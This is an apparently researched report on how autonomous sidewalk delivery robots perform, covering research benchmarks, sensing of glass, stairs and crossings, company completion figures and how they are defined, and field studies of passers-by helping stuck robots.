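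MIMIC, an earlier system from the same laboratory, teaches a robot to steer back when it drifts off its path. People rarely drive a robot onto the grass, so a model that learns from their driving has few examples of how to get back. After a small error, it ends up somewhere unfamiliar and makes a bigger one. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, built a rough 3D model of each recorded scene and moved the robot's path sideways within it. They then generated the pictures the camera would have taken from there and trained the model on them to steer back. On street routes of 20 to 400 metres, MIMIC reached its goal in 90 per cent of trials but avoided pedestrians in only 76 per cent. The 400-metre route took four interventions.

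### Longer routes and more data

Simulation allows much longer tests. In *SidewalkBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared nine navigation models on 36.5 kilometres of simulated routes, putting the robot back on course after each failure. The best model collided, left the pavement or froze 0.68 times per 100 metres. At that rate, a food delivery robot, which drives about two kilometres to reach a customer, would need 13.6 takeovers per delivery, or about one every two minutes.

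The models in the benchmark had only a camera and, for a fair comparison, no useful information about the route. Commercial robots have more sensors, and most have a map, so the result is not an estimate for the robots already on the streets, even though the team includes people from Coco Robotics. It does show how much the extra sensors and maps have to contribute.

More training data greatly reduced failures. The best model, an adapted version of the driver-assistance software openpilot, failed 7.57 times per 100 metres after training on 10 hours of pavement driving, 2.59 times after 100 hours and 0.68 times after 1,000 hours. The design of the model mattered less. An older model, ViNT, failed about 25 times per 100 metres with its original training, but 1.24 times after retraining on 300 hours of pavement driving.

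A hundred times more data thus cut failures to about an eleventh. If that trend continued, reducing takeovers to one in ten deliveries would require about ten million hours of driving. A fleet of 2,000 robots working ten hours a day would drive that many hours in about 16 months. But the benchmark's models learned from people driving robots, and a fleet that mostly drives itself produces such recordings much more slowly. The trend may also flatten, because examples of rare situations take longer to collect.

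### Finding the way without mapping the city first

Delivery companies usually map a city before they start work there. In *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026), a robot from the Swiss university ETH Zurich managed without this preparation. The robot, which has legs with wheels on the ends, used walking directions from an online map instead.

WayTrace divides the work between two vision-language models. The first runs on a remote server. Every two seconds, it uses the directions, a satellite picture and recent camera images to choose a short command such as "cross the road to the left". The second runs on the robot and draws the path for that command onto the current camera image. Separate software follows the path and avoids obstacles, so the robot can keep moving until the next command arrives.

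WayTrace needs a satellite position only accurate enough to identify the next instruction. This is useful between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is often poor. On ten simulated routes through Zurich's old town, WayTrace completed 83 per cent of its missions with perfect positioning and 63 per cent with a typical error of seven metres. Systems that drive from one satellite coordinate to the next fell below 25 per cent and left the pavement or crossing about ten times as often.

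On real streets, the robot finished three trips of up to 426 metres through a busy city centre without help. It also completed a 1.37-kilometre trip along country paths and across a campus, with two short interventions. It travelled at about 1.1 metres per second, a slow walking pace. This is some of the best evidence that a robot can transfer its navigation skills to streets nobody has mapped for it, but four trips in one country don't show that it would do so reliably.

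### Passing people

Liu and colleagues also tested how the nine models reacted to pedestrians. Each situation had 100 simulated scenarios, which the team ran five times. For a run to count as a success, the robot usually had to reach a goal 10 to 20 metres away without hitting anything or leaving the walkway.

| Situation | Average success of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 39% | 82% |
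| One person standing in the way | 32% | 83% |
| A group talking | 17% | 48% |
| A queue | 12% | 35% |
| Someone walking straight at the robot | 17% | 44% |
| Someone cutting across its path | 20% | 65% |
| Someone overtaking | 43% | 95% |
| People on a crossing | 4% | 14% |
| Someone signalling it to stop | 2% | 12% |

No model did best at everything. The adapted openpilot model was best at getting round a person who was standing still, but it succeeded only 16 per cent of the time when someone walked straight at it. Groups were hard partly because the scoring required the robot to go round the whole group. A robot that drove between two people talking failed even if it touched neither.

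The simulated pedestrians were less cooperative than most real ones. In the frontal test, the person kept walking towards the robot. In the test with someone cutting across, the software set the person's speed so that the two would collide unless the robot reacted. A robot may do much better on a street than in the benchmark, but only because real people usually step aside. It would have more trouble with people who can't easily move or haven't noticed it.

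### Crossing a road

In simulation, the adapted openpilot model reached the other side of an empty crossing in 95 per cent of attempts. When the team added pedestrians walking in both directions, the model failed every time. The robot had to stay on the crossing, avoid people approaching from in front and behind, and find the ramp on the far side, all at once.

Liu and colleagues gave FlowPilot further targeted training on simulated examples. Its success rate on crowded crossings rose from 14 to 69 per cent in simulation, and from 0 to 40 per cent in a small test on a real crossing. Teaching FlowPilot to recognise a stop signal raised its success rate from 0 to about 50 per cent, both in simulation and on the street. These gains suggest that the first models failed mainly for lack of examples, but a robot that fails at more than half of crowded crossings is not ready to use them alone.

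These results mostly show whether a robot can stay on the crossing and avoid people. They give little evidence of whether it can judge the speed of an approaching car, where a mistake would do the most harm. WayTrace's trips through the city centre included real crossings, but too few to measure how often a rare error happens.

At some crossings, a robot also needs to press a button to get a green light, which it cannot do without an arm. Some delivery robots ask a passer-by to press it for them. A child can press the button in a second, but no improvement in navigation software would enable a robot without an arm to do so.

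The robot's request for help usually works on a busy street, but late at night it may have to wait for a passerby or for a remote operator to find another route. A wireless link to the traffic lights would solve the problem, as badge readers do for the hospital robot Moxi, but the city would have to install it. The company's records may also miss this kind of help.

### Rain, snow and poor light

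Weather affects a robot's sensors and its wheels. Snow hides the edge of the pavement and narrows the clear path, while water on a lens blurs the picture. Learned systems also have little bad weather in their training data. MIMIC found this in its recordings of human driving and used software to change the lighting and appearance of each scene while keeping its shape. This teaches a model to recognise a kerb in different conditions, but not how a wheel behaves on ice.

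FlowPilot's night trials provide evidence about how robots perform in poor light, but the evidence for rain and snow is weaker. Avride says its robots can work in moderate rain and snow, and Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, says its four-legged robot Spot can cross ice. Both are company claims rather than counts of successful trips. Starship suspends service after heavy snow, which suggests that snow limits robots in practice and that the people who clear the pavements are part of the robots' backup.

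### Why robots miss glass

A clean window is hard to detect because a camera pointed at it mostly records what is behind the glass or reflected in it (*GlassGuard*, 2026). Software that estimates distance from the image therefore tends to give the distance to the wall or tree on the other side.

Lidar has a similar problem. Most of the laser light goes through the pane and bounces off something behind it, so the sensor registers the glass as open space. The glass reflects a small part of the light as a mirror would, so this part returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the glass almost head-on. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), depth sensors therefore often give a wrong measurement or none at all.

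Dirt makes glass easier to detect because it scatters light in all directions, so some of the light reaches a sensor at any angle to the glass. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that bus shelters collect dirt and snow over the winter and that a rainstorm can then wash them clean. A robot might therefore avoid a shelter for months, then fail to detect it after a spring rain.

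Using several sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so both can miss a clean pane of glass. Serve said all three sensors failed at once when one of its robots went through a bus shelter in Chicago. Ultrasound is a better complement because sound bounces off glass. But it gives a coarse picture, and *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) notes that it measures direction imprecisely. The study's solution is for drones to touch the suspected pane, which would be less acceptable for a delivery robot on a crowded pavement.

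Other researchers combine sensors that work at different angles. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a design in which lidar detects glass it faces nearly head-on, while a camera that measures the polarisation of light detects glass at a slant. GlassGuard instead uses an image model to find the glass in a photograph, then works out the pane's position from lidar measurements of the surroundings. It checks the angle before adding the pane to the robot's map. This method makes up for the missing measurements of the glass, but it needs something solid nearby to measure.

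### How Avride uses a second model

A robot can detect every object and still misunderstand the situation. A police officer on the pavement may be walking home or guarding a crime scene, and the robot should behave differently in each case. Avride's scene-checking model is meant to catch such situations.

Nefedov explains that the robot blurs faces and number plates in its snapshots and sends them to the model throughout the drive, rather than only when it is unsure. This is an important advantage because a robot that has misread a scene may not detect the error, and so would not request advice.

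The model describes the scene and adds a tag if it recognises a situation on the engineers' list. The tag only alerts a remote assistant, and the robot does not act on it. The assistant then makes sure the robot gives way to emergency workers or stays out of a closed area. In Nefedov's example, the robot had already stopped for first responders moving a patient on a trolley when the model called in a person to watch.

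Avride first used the system to find unusual scenes worth saving as training data. Nefedov says the company began using it for live alerts because it proved "exceptionally accurate" at finding such scenes, but he gives no measurements. The system can miss many unusual scenes and still collect useful training data, but a missed live alert may mean that a robot drives through wet cement.

The model also receives a snapshot only every five seconds. A robot moving at walking pace covers about seven metres in that time, so it could reach the cement before the model has received a picture of it, let alone before a person has opened the video. The system is better suited to large scenes that the robot approaches slowly, such as a street full of fire engines. Avride hopes eventually to run the model on the robot itself, which would remove the need for a connection, but a person would still be needed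 unless Avride also let the robot act on the model's answer.

### Kerbs and stairs

A robot on ordinary wheels generally has to find a ramp to get onto a pavement. In the simulated tests on empty crossings, one model covered 96 per cent of the route on average but succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts. It often crossed the road and then missed the ramp.

Legs let a robot climb kerbs and stairs. The strongest field test is in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. The researchers entered it in the 2025 Tsukuba Challenge, an annual outdoor trial in Japan. The course of about 2.8 kilometres ran among pedestrians from the city hall, past a railway station, through a park and back.

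The researchers chose a route with three staircases. The first had three steps, each 13 centimetres high, and the second had 18 steps and a landing. The third had eight steps of about 20 centimetres, in a wood where leaves and twigs covered the ground. The robot finished four of its six runs unaided and the other two with human help. This is encouraging, but with so few runs it is consistent with a true rate of unaided success anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

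The team had mapped the area with a sensor-equipped bicycle and marked each staircase on the route, so that the robot would switch to a different way of moving at each one without having to find the stairs itself. At crossings, the robot had to stop by itself, but a person walking with it then checked that it was safe to continue.

The robot needed the second way of moving because the motors at the tops of its legs overheated on long drives. On flat ground, it lifted its feet about twice a second to relieve these motors, but it kept its wheels on the ground when climbing stairs. In simulation at 0.4 metres per second, the stair-climbing method succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on steps up to 23 centimetres high, compared with 7 centimetres for the flat-ground method. When the researchers locked the legs and used only the wheels, the robot could not climb any stairs.

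### Carrying parcels to the doorstep

In March 2026, Amazon bought Rivr, a Zurich company that makes a similar kind of robot. It had shut down Scout, its own pavement robot, in 2022. According to PYMNTS's *Physical AI’s Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet*, Amazon plans to test Rivr's robots as helpers for its delivery workers, carrying parcels from the van to the doorstep. The robots would skip the long drive along the pavement and have a person close by, so even a successful test would not show that they could manage alone.

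Boston Dynamics has a similar plan for Spot. A driver loads boxes onto a small conveyor on the robot's back, and the robot carries them to the house and sets them down. In its pilot, the company aims for Spot and a driver to deliver 200 packages a day, five days a week, or about one every two and a half minutes over an eight-hour day. The company has also shown Spot delivering a carton of eggs, which demonstrates careful handling. Neither the target nor the demonstration gives a success rate.

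PYMNTS reports that Spot costs about $75,000 and that neither company has shown, at scale, that its robot would make enough deliveries to pay for itself. Even if a robot became good at climbing stairs, it could therefore still be less economical than having the driver, who is already at the van, carry the package to the door.

### Doors, lifts and the handover

A porch is easier to reach than a flat because the robot doesn't have to go inside. To reach a flat, it may have to open the street door, which can be heavy, locked, self-closing and made of glass. The best results for doors are the two filmed successes in Holson's contest, one with a push door and one with a self-closing pull door, but neither task included a lock.

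The most relevant evidence on lifts is Moxi's daily work in hospitals. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because hospitals use the robot around patients and staff, but it is not a trial that counts successes and failures. A delivery robot would also have to use a different lift at almost every address, and residents might not want to share the lift with it.

The handover is simple at present because the customer does most of it. A robot that leaves parcels on the doorstep, as Spot does, does not need the customer to be there, but it has to reach the right door. Paige Miller, Spot's product manager, says drones have left packages in the middle of the yard because they could not get to the porch. With hot food, somebody still has to notice that it has arrived.

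| Step | Best evidence | Where | Who helps when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a pavement | FlowPilot drove 98.8% of 2.8 km by itself | Public streets | Safety operator in the trial; remote operator in commercial service |
| Passing people | Best models succeeded in 35–95% of cases, depending on what people did | Simulation | Pedestrians who step aside; remote operator |
| Crossing a road | WayTrace finished three city-centre trips without help; FlowPilot managed 40% of crowded crossings in a small test | Public streets | Remote operator; passer-by who presses the button |
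| Rain and snow | Company claims | Commercial service | People who clear the pavement; field staff |
| Kerbs and stairs | Go2-W finished six runs with three staircases each, four of them unaided | Public course, mapped beforehand | Person walking with the robot |
| Opening doors | One filmed success on each of two kinds of door | Demonstration | Customer, who comes outside |
| Using lifts | Moxi's daily work | Hospitals | Hospital staff |
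| Handing over the goods | Spot delivered a carton of eggs | Company demonstration | Delivery driver or customer |

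## What delivery companies report about their own fleets

Researchers have tested pavement robots over a few kilometres of street at a time, while delivery companies' robots have driven millions of kilometres. The companies should therefore have the best records of how often a delivery needs a person, but they rarely publish them. They do publish many other figures about their fleets, though many of these cover something narrower than the headline suggests.

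### Starship's ten million deliveries

Starship Technologies' announcement *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (28 April 2026) reports the largest total, more than 10 million deliveries. It also reports over 3,000 robots in eight countries, 22 million kilometres travelled and about 200 million road crossings. Deliveries therefore average about 2.2 kilometres and 20 crossings, and Avride reports a similar number of crossings per delivery in Jersey City.

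A year earlier, Starship had passed 8 million deliveries (Oitzman, 2025, *Starship Technologies surpasses 8M autonomous deliveries*). The fleet therefore made about two million deliveries in twelve months, or about 5,500 a day, which is only two or three per robot. Food On Demand reports that Avride's robots average ten deliveries a day each, and more than 25 when demand surges. Part of the gap may come from campus robots sitting idle during holidays, or from Avride counting only the robots in service.

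Avride reported one million deliveries by November 2026, including 180,000 in October. Because nearly a fifth of that total comes from a single month, it is a better guide to the current software than a total built up over a decade. At ten deliveries a day each, about 580 robots could have made the October deliveries.

Starship also says that its robots cross roads more than 125,000 times a day "without active human supervision". This could be true even if people help the robots a good deal. The robots notify a human assistant whenever they stop, and an assistant who helps only then is not actively supervising them.

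The number of crossings is also a poor measure of progress. Starship Technologies' *Robots have now travelled over 10 million km* (2023) gave a higher daily count for a smaller fleet. The count was lower again in estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, although the fleet had grown.

| Starship's announcement | Robots | Crossings per day |
|---|---|---|
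| April 2023 | Over 2,000 | 140,000 |
| April 2025 | Over 2,000 | 125,000 |
| Partnership with Uber Eats | 2,700 | 100,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 3,000 | Over 125,000 |

One possible explanation is that the company changed what it counted. In April 2025, Starship Technologies described the 125,000 as crossings of "roads and driveways", while its other announcements mention only roads. Crossing an empty driveway is much easier than crossing a main road. The mix of campuses and cities may also have changed. Either way, crossing is routine for these robots, but the number doesn't measure how often a person helped.

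### Kilometres and parcels

Distance travelled has a similar weakness. A robot that blocks a narrow pavement for five minutes while waiting for help adds nothing to the total, so the figure is almost useless for measuring how much robots obstruct pavements.

Neolix, a Chinese company whose driverless vans carry parcels and groceries on roads, has the largest total distance. Its fleet of more than 16,000 vehicles in 15 countries has passed 100 million kilometres, according to S&P Global's *Neolix surpasses 100 million kilometers milestone with autonomous fleet worldwide*. This is an average of about 6,250 kilometres per van. The record is evidence about driving in traffic, where Neolix has far more experience than any pavement robot company, but not about dealing with kerbs and pedestrians. The total also includes trips that went wrong, such as one mentioned in Dagens PS's *Milstolpen*, in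 which a Neolix van ignored the signs at some roadworks and drove into wet cement. Avride's scene-checking model looks for this kind of hazard.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, counts its robots' deliveries in parcels. Chou (2021), in *Alibaba's Driverless Robots Just Made Their One Millionth E-commerce Delivery*, reports that 200 robots delivered over a million parcels within a year of their launch. Each robot could carry about 50 parcels, so this might have taken as few as 20,000 full loads. A Starship robot usually carries one customer's order at a time. Comparing Alibaba's million with Starship's ten million would therefore overstate how much experience Alibaba's robots had at getting around.

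### Serve's 99.9 per cent

Serve Robotics publishes the best-known reliability figure. PYMNTS put Serve's completion rate at 99.8 per cent in July 2026. Chief executive Ali Kashani told investors in November that the rate had been 99.9 per cent in both the second and third quarters, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. If both figures use the same method, Serve's failures fell from two per thousand deliveries to one.

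Kashani explained that the rate covers "deliveries we pick up". It apparently excludes deliveries where the robot breaks down on its way to the restaurant, and orders that the restaurant gives to a human courier because the robot is late. Serve's measure is therefore narrower than a completion rate for every delivery the company dispatches. It also includes deliveries that people rescued.

Coco Robotics uses a stricter definition of success. In Asplund's 2025 interview, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Singer counts an order as a failure if it arrives late or cold and the company has to refund it. In his example, a company earns $1 of profit on each of 100 orders, and each failure costs it a $50 refund. At 98 per cent reliability, two refunds wipe out the $100 profit. At 99 per cent, the company keeps $50, and at 99.9 per cent it would keep $95 on average.

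This is why completion rates matter so much to the companies. Rash said Coco's target was a completion rate "approaching at least three nines", or 99.9 per cent. He guessed that human drivers fail on 2 to 5 per cent of orders, but said he didn't have exact numbers.

If his guess is right, Serve's robots might appear at least twenty times as reliable as couriers. But late meals count as failures in one figure and probably not in the other. Couriers also do the steps that robots leave to restaurant staff and customers. For a fair comparison, a platform would have to take the same orders, count every failure from the moment the customer pays, and record how much help the robots received.

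### One day, four reliability figures

Suppose a company's robots make 1,000 trips in one day, and 998 orders reach the customer. A remote worker helps on 150 of the successful trips, and staff visit the robot on another ten. Each trip lasts 25 minutes, and each remote session lasts one minute. The company could publish any of four figures based on these invented numbers.

| What the company measures | Calculation | Result |
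|---|---|---|
| Orders that arrived | 998 of 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Trip time without remote help | 24,850 of 25,000 minutes | 99.4% |
| Orders that arrived without a staff visit | 988 of 1,000 | 98.8% |
| Orders that arrived without remote help or a visit | 838 of 1,000 | 83.8% |

The company could truthfully advertise its robots as autonomous over 99 per cent of the time, even though about one trip in six needed a person. Sacra, a research firm, uses this kind of measure when it says that Starship's fleet operates autonomously "over 99% of the time". At Starship's top speed of about 6 kilometres per hour, the 2.2 kilometres of driving per delivery take 22 minutes, and one per cent of that is 13 seconds. The share of time would be the same whether the robots needed 13 seconds of help on every delivery or a little over two minutes on one delivery in ten.

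Definitions can also change the lowest figure in the table. If an assistant only approved a route in 120 of the 150 remote sessions, while the robot kept control, a company that counts remote driving but not remote assistance would report that 95.8 per cent of orders arrived without intervention. Passers-by could also free the robot on another 30 trips without changing any of the figures, because the company might never find out.

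Serve's denominator includes only orders that robots picked up, so using it would hide a different problem, which is robots not turning up. If restaurants had given another 20 orders to human couriers for that reason, the robots would have delivered only 97.8 per cent of the orders meant for them, but still 99.8 per cent of those they picked up.

Even the share of trips with help is not enough to work out how much human work the robots need. If the 150 remote sessions lasted ten seconds each, they would take 25 minutes in total, but at ten minutes each they would take 25 hours. To judge how far the robots depend on people, an outsider would need the number of interventions per trip and the minutes of human work, with field visits counted separately.

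### The missing figure

Jaimin (2026) writes in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* that neither Starship nor Serve discloses how often a remote worker has to help. He thinks this rate determines whether a delivery robot replaces a courier or just shifts the work to someone at a desk.

Serve has to publish audited accounts every year, so it is the company most likely to reveal the figure. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) lists two operating measures under "key metrics": the number of robots making deliveries and the hours they were available. Neither measures human help. On Serve's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, an analyst asked whether buying a company called Vayu had improved the robots' speed or the ratio of robots to people. According to the summary in StatementDog's *Serve Robotics Inc (SERV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the reply was that it was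 too early to give figures.

Starship has come closest to answering whether delivery robots can work without human backup. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* reports the company's claim to have cut interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths, but doesn't give the rate before or after. A fall from eight interventions per kilometre to one would leave about two per delivery, so the robots would still depend heavily on people. A fall from 0.08 to 0.01 would leave one in every 45 deliveries, and the robots would be close to working alone.

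MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers* (2018) reported that Starship's robots needed help "a lot of the time". Each robot cost $5,500, and the company wanted to cut that to $2,250. Starship's Kristjan Korjus said this target meant that "every sensor is quite crappy".

The fleet's annual distance has also grown much faster than interventions per kilometre have fallen. The fleet drove 116,000 kilometres in 2018 and 5.2 million in 2025, about 45 times as far. If the seven-eighths reduction in interventions per kilometre covers the same years, the total number of interventions rose more than fivefold.

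Coco calls its newest robot, Coco 2, a "shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Coco Robotics (2026) cites millions of miles of driving data and a faster onboard computer, but neither shows how much human help the robots still get. Rash had told Asplund that labour, mostly remote operators, was one of the business's two major costs, and that a company would always need some remote operators. He thought it unwise to have nobody who could step in when the fleet ran into trouble.

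Companies have understandable reasons to keep the number private. Competitors could use it to estimate labour costs, and readers could easily misinterpret it, because a cautious robot that requests help at every doubtful crossing would look worse than a reckless one that never does. But these are better reasons to publish the number with definitions than to withhold it.

Even a complete company log would leave out some of the help robots get from passers-by. In Finland, Starship's biggest market, a director at its supermarket partner has had to ask people not to lift the robots out of snowdrifts, because each weighs about 35 kilograms and they could hurt themselves. Cities could require operators to record such help as a condition of their permits. Vancouver would be well placed to do this, since its council has approved Serve's proposal for a pilot that has not yet started.

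### Why falling costs are weak evidence of autonomy

The companies have a reasonable argument that outsiders don't need to know how often people intervene. If robots needed a person's constant attention, they could not be cheaper than couriers, and nobody would build thousands of them. Starship says its deliveries already cost $3–4 less than a human rider's. Heinla, its chief executive, wants to get the cost below £1 per delivery and says the company is "not very far away".

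A cost that low would limit how much human help the robots could receive. If remote work cost £15 an hour, £1 would pay for four minutes, with nothing left for the robot, its battery or its repairs. £1 would buy more time if the operators worked in countries with lower wages. Coco, for example, can switch an operator between robots in different countries. The cost figures also come from Starship itself, which does not explain whether they include field staff, idle robots and software development.

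Serve's accounts are more informative, and they look much worse. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $3.2 million in revenue, spent $12 million providing its services, and lost $64.1 million overall. Nearly half of its food delivery revenue came from advertising on the robots.

Serve had deployed more than 2,000 robots, and an average of 792, including its hospital robots, were making deliveries during that quarter. For each working robot, it took in about $45 a day and spent $167 a day providing the service. At $20 an hour, $167 would pay for about eight hours of human work. But much of the money must go on repairs and depreciation, and Serve may record some remote workers' wages under another heading. The accounts could therefore fit either a few minutes of human help per robot per day or several hours.

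The losses do not show that the robots are unreliable either. Serve spent $20.3 million in the same quarter on research and development, which a mature company might not need. Its main commercial problem was too few orders. In early July, analysts expected revenue of $26 million for the year (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). A month later, Serve told investors to expect only $9–10 million because Uber Eats was sending fewer orders than planned. Serve raised its forecast to $12 million in November as business from DoorDash and Grubhub grew.

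The cost of each delivery depends heavily on how many orders a robot gets. PhillyVoice reports that an Avride robot is worth roughly $10,000. If it lasts three years and makes ten deliveries a day, the robot adds about 90 cents to the cost of each delivery. At two deliveries a day, it adds more than $4.50. A company could cut its cost per delivery substantially by finding more customers, even if its robots needed help just as often.

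Kashani told investors that Serve's cost-cutting programmes had saved about a million dollars in the third quarter. He gave two examples, cheaper repairs and a cheaper way of getting the robots onto the street each day. He also said that better autonomy was reducing the staff needed to support the robots, but did not say by how much.

Growth is similarly ambiguous evidence. Starship had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 in 2025, and no company could have grown that much if every robot needed its own driver and several mechanics. But investors paid for much of the industry's growth. Starship raised $50 million in October 2025, and Serve raised almost $85 million by selling shares on the stock market in the first half of 2026. Plans are weaker evidence still. Rash predicted in 2025 that Coco would have around 10,000 robots in 2026, up from about 1,000, but by February 2026 the company was talking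 about "thousands".

Starship says that robots now make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, according to Jaimin. A supermarket chain would be unlikely to keep using a service that often lost orders, so this repeat business is good evidence that the robots, with their human backup, do a useful job in a country with hard winters. It doesn't show how much of that job the robots do and how much people do.

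### Delivery drones

Drones avoid most pavement obstacles, such as kerbs and pushchairs, by flying over them. Zipline, an American drone company, had made about 1.45 million deliveries by April 2025, according to Oitzman, compared with Starship's 8 million. Zipline's total doesn't show how many pilots watched the drones or how many drones crashed, and the totals for pavement robots have similar gaps.

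The hard part of a drone delivery is putting the parcel down. Delivery drones usually stay in the air and either lower the package on a line or drop it from a low height. That works well over a large garden, but a city street may have no safe place to leave a package, and Rash said unattended food on the kerb would be stolen within seconds. Coco's customers take an average of about three minutes to come out, and some take 10 or 15. A pavement robot can wait with its lid locked, but a drone would have to hover, which drains its battery.

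Weight also limits drones, because they have to hold up everything they carry. Carrying a couple of pizzas and a large bottle of cola takes a lot of power for a drone but makes little difference to a wheeled robot. Singer, who is a pilot, added that even large airliners get delayed, cancelled and rerouted, which he blamed mostly on air traffic control. Both men sell a competing product, but Rash conceded that drones make sense in the countryside and for urgent medical supplies.

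Drones also can't use the pavement robot's main safety measure, which is to stop and wait for a person. A drone in trouble has to keep flying or land, and it may be over a road or a playground at the time. The sky is easier to navigate than a pavement, but a drone has much less time to get help.

### Services that closed

Amazon and FedEx have both given up their delivery robots, Scout and Roxo. Companies stop announcing milestones when they close a programme, so the current totals come only from companies still running delivery robots. The industry's full record, including the closed programmes, is probably less impressive.

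Companies that stay in business also withdraw from some cities. Starship removed its robots from Sheffield in August 2026, five months after launching there with Uber Eats. According to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026), the company said that the pilot had ended and that it would review the results before deciding whether to return. That explanation is consistent with weak demand, high costs or trouble on the pavements.

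Starship's move from American campuses to city groceries involves more than 1,200 robots. Jaimin sees this as a public bet that the robots now need help rarely enough to work on ordinary streets. Starship may equally be moving because it expects grocery orders to be more profitable than student meals.

Decisions like these can change a company's reliability figures even if the robots stay the same. Suppose a fleet attempts the same number of deliveries in each of ten cities, and completes 99.9 per cent in nine of them and 98 per cent in the tenth. Its overall rate is 99.7 per cent. If the company leaves the tenth city, the rate rises to 99.9 per cent.

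## What outside observers and incident reports show

### Researchers who followed the robots

To see the help that company records leave out, a few researchers have spent days on the street with the robots.

Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied people who helped Starship's robots in Tallinn, Estonia. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed a pilot that the city of Pittsburgh ran with Kiwibot, now called Robot.com. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed Starship's robots at work in two English towns. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked beside robots in two districts of Seoul.

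| Place | When | Time in the field | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | December 2021 | Four days | Starship |
| Pittsburgh | June to December 2021 | 25 hours over 16 visits | Kiwibot, never more than three at once |
| Milton Keynes and Northampton | August 2022 to March 2023 | Three days, about 12 hours of video | Starship |
| Seoul | Mid-2024 or later | One week in each district | Two companies, up to six robots at once |

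The robots in the first three studies are now old, so the studies are better evidence of how people treat a robot in trouble than of how often today's robots get into trouble.

### Strangers who free stuck robots

Heavy snow covered Tallinn on two of the four days, and the robots often got stuck. In her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) describes five occasions when strangers helped a robot. Three times, they cleared the snow with a foot or pushed the robot. Another time, someone lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and once someone pressed the button at a crossing.

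Dobrosovestnova looked for places with many robots and did not count their trips, so the five rescues can't be used to calculate a rate, but other evidence suggests they were not unusual. She collected 194 posts about the robots from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, and several described similar rescues. One person said a robot stuck in the snow had asked for help in a synthesised voice. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that a police patrol stopped traffic so that a robot could cross a snowy road.

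In Pittsburgh, the robots got stuck even without snow. They weighed 34 pounds, and a crack in the pavement could stop one. One robot stopped at a vacuum hose that a shop had run across the pavement to a van, an obstacle a courier would have stepped over. The robot turned round, drove off and came back to try again, until a construction worker lifted the hose.

The pilot took place in fairly easy conditions. The company kept the robots in during heavy rain and snow, and many of the routes were on wide or quiet pavements. It had already found much of one neighbourhood too difficult because the pavements were cracked or missing. Only nine of the roughly 1,400 deliveries were real orders, and the rest were simulated trips with no cargo. The pilot therefore provides evidence about driving, but very little about whether people wanted the service.

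Help from strangers is also unreliable. A man in Pittsburgh posed his dog beside a stuck robot for a photograph and did nothing to free it. Late in the pilot, Kiwibot's robots began to sound a siren and show "HELP ME" on their screens. A woman on the phone walked over, read the message and nudged a robot out of a grate with her foot. Weinberg and colleagues think the written message worked better than the siren, which people could take as a warning to keep away.

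Designers have started to plan for robots needing help from bystanders. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) say robots will inevitably need this help, for example to press a crossing button, and study playful ways of asking for it.

Some people object to helping the robots for free. One of the posts from Tallinn told readers not to give "free labor" to the company and to let stuck robots rust. *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care* (Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth, 2023) discusses whether such help counts as work. One reason to call it work is that it saves the company a field visit. But a woman in Pittsburgh who lifted a robot out of a rut patted it on the lid and walked off smiling, which looks more like kindness. Either way, the robots needed help, which is what matters for judging how well they manage alone.

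Another post raised the practical objection that developers need to see failures to fix them. Friendly neighbourhoods could also make a robot look more capable than it is by hiding its failures.

### Making room

Pelikan and colleagues argue that rescues are only a small part of what people do for the robots. People mostly help by making room, and they do it so smoothly that hardly anyone notices.

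In one clip, a restaurant worker is taking a delivery through a hatch in the pavement. As a robot approaches, he pulls his trolley back, waits to put down a traffic cone, then pulls the trolley in twice more as the robot changes direction. This takes ten seconds. In other clips, two people walking side by side fall into single file, and a man squeezed between a robot and a lamppost turns sideways and lifts his bag.

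People make room for robots as they do for human couriers, but human couriers also make room for other people. One window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for a robot, but it slowed down in the gap, where a person would have hurried through. He told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick.

The robots also had trouble with things that residents understand at a glance. On rubbish collection day, bins on the pavement repeatedly stopped a robot for between 30 seconds and over a minute. Scaffolding stopped one for a minute. Another robot braked for no visible reason, and the pedestrian behind nearly fell over it. Drivers learn to keep their distance in case the car ahead brakes, but pedestrians don't expect sudden stops on an open pavement. *Robots Among Us*, a study from San José State University, found that people were unsure where a robot would go next because it gives none of the eye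 contact or body language they rely on.

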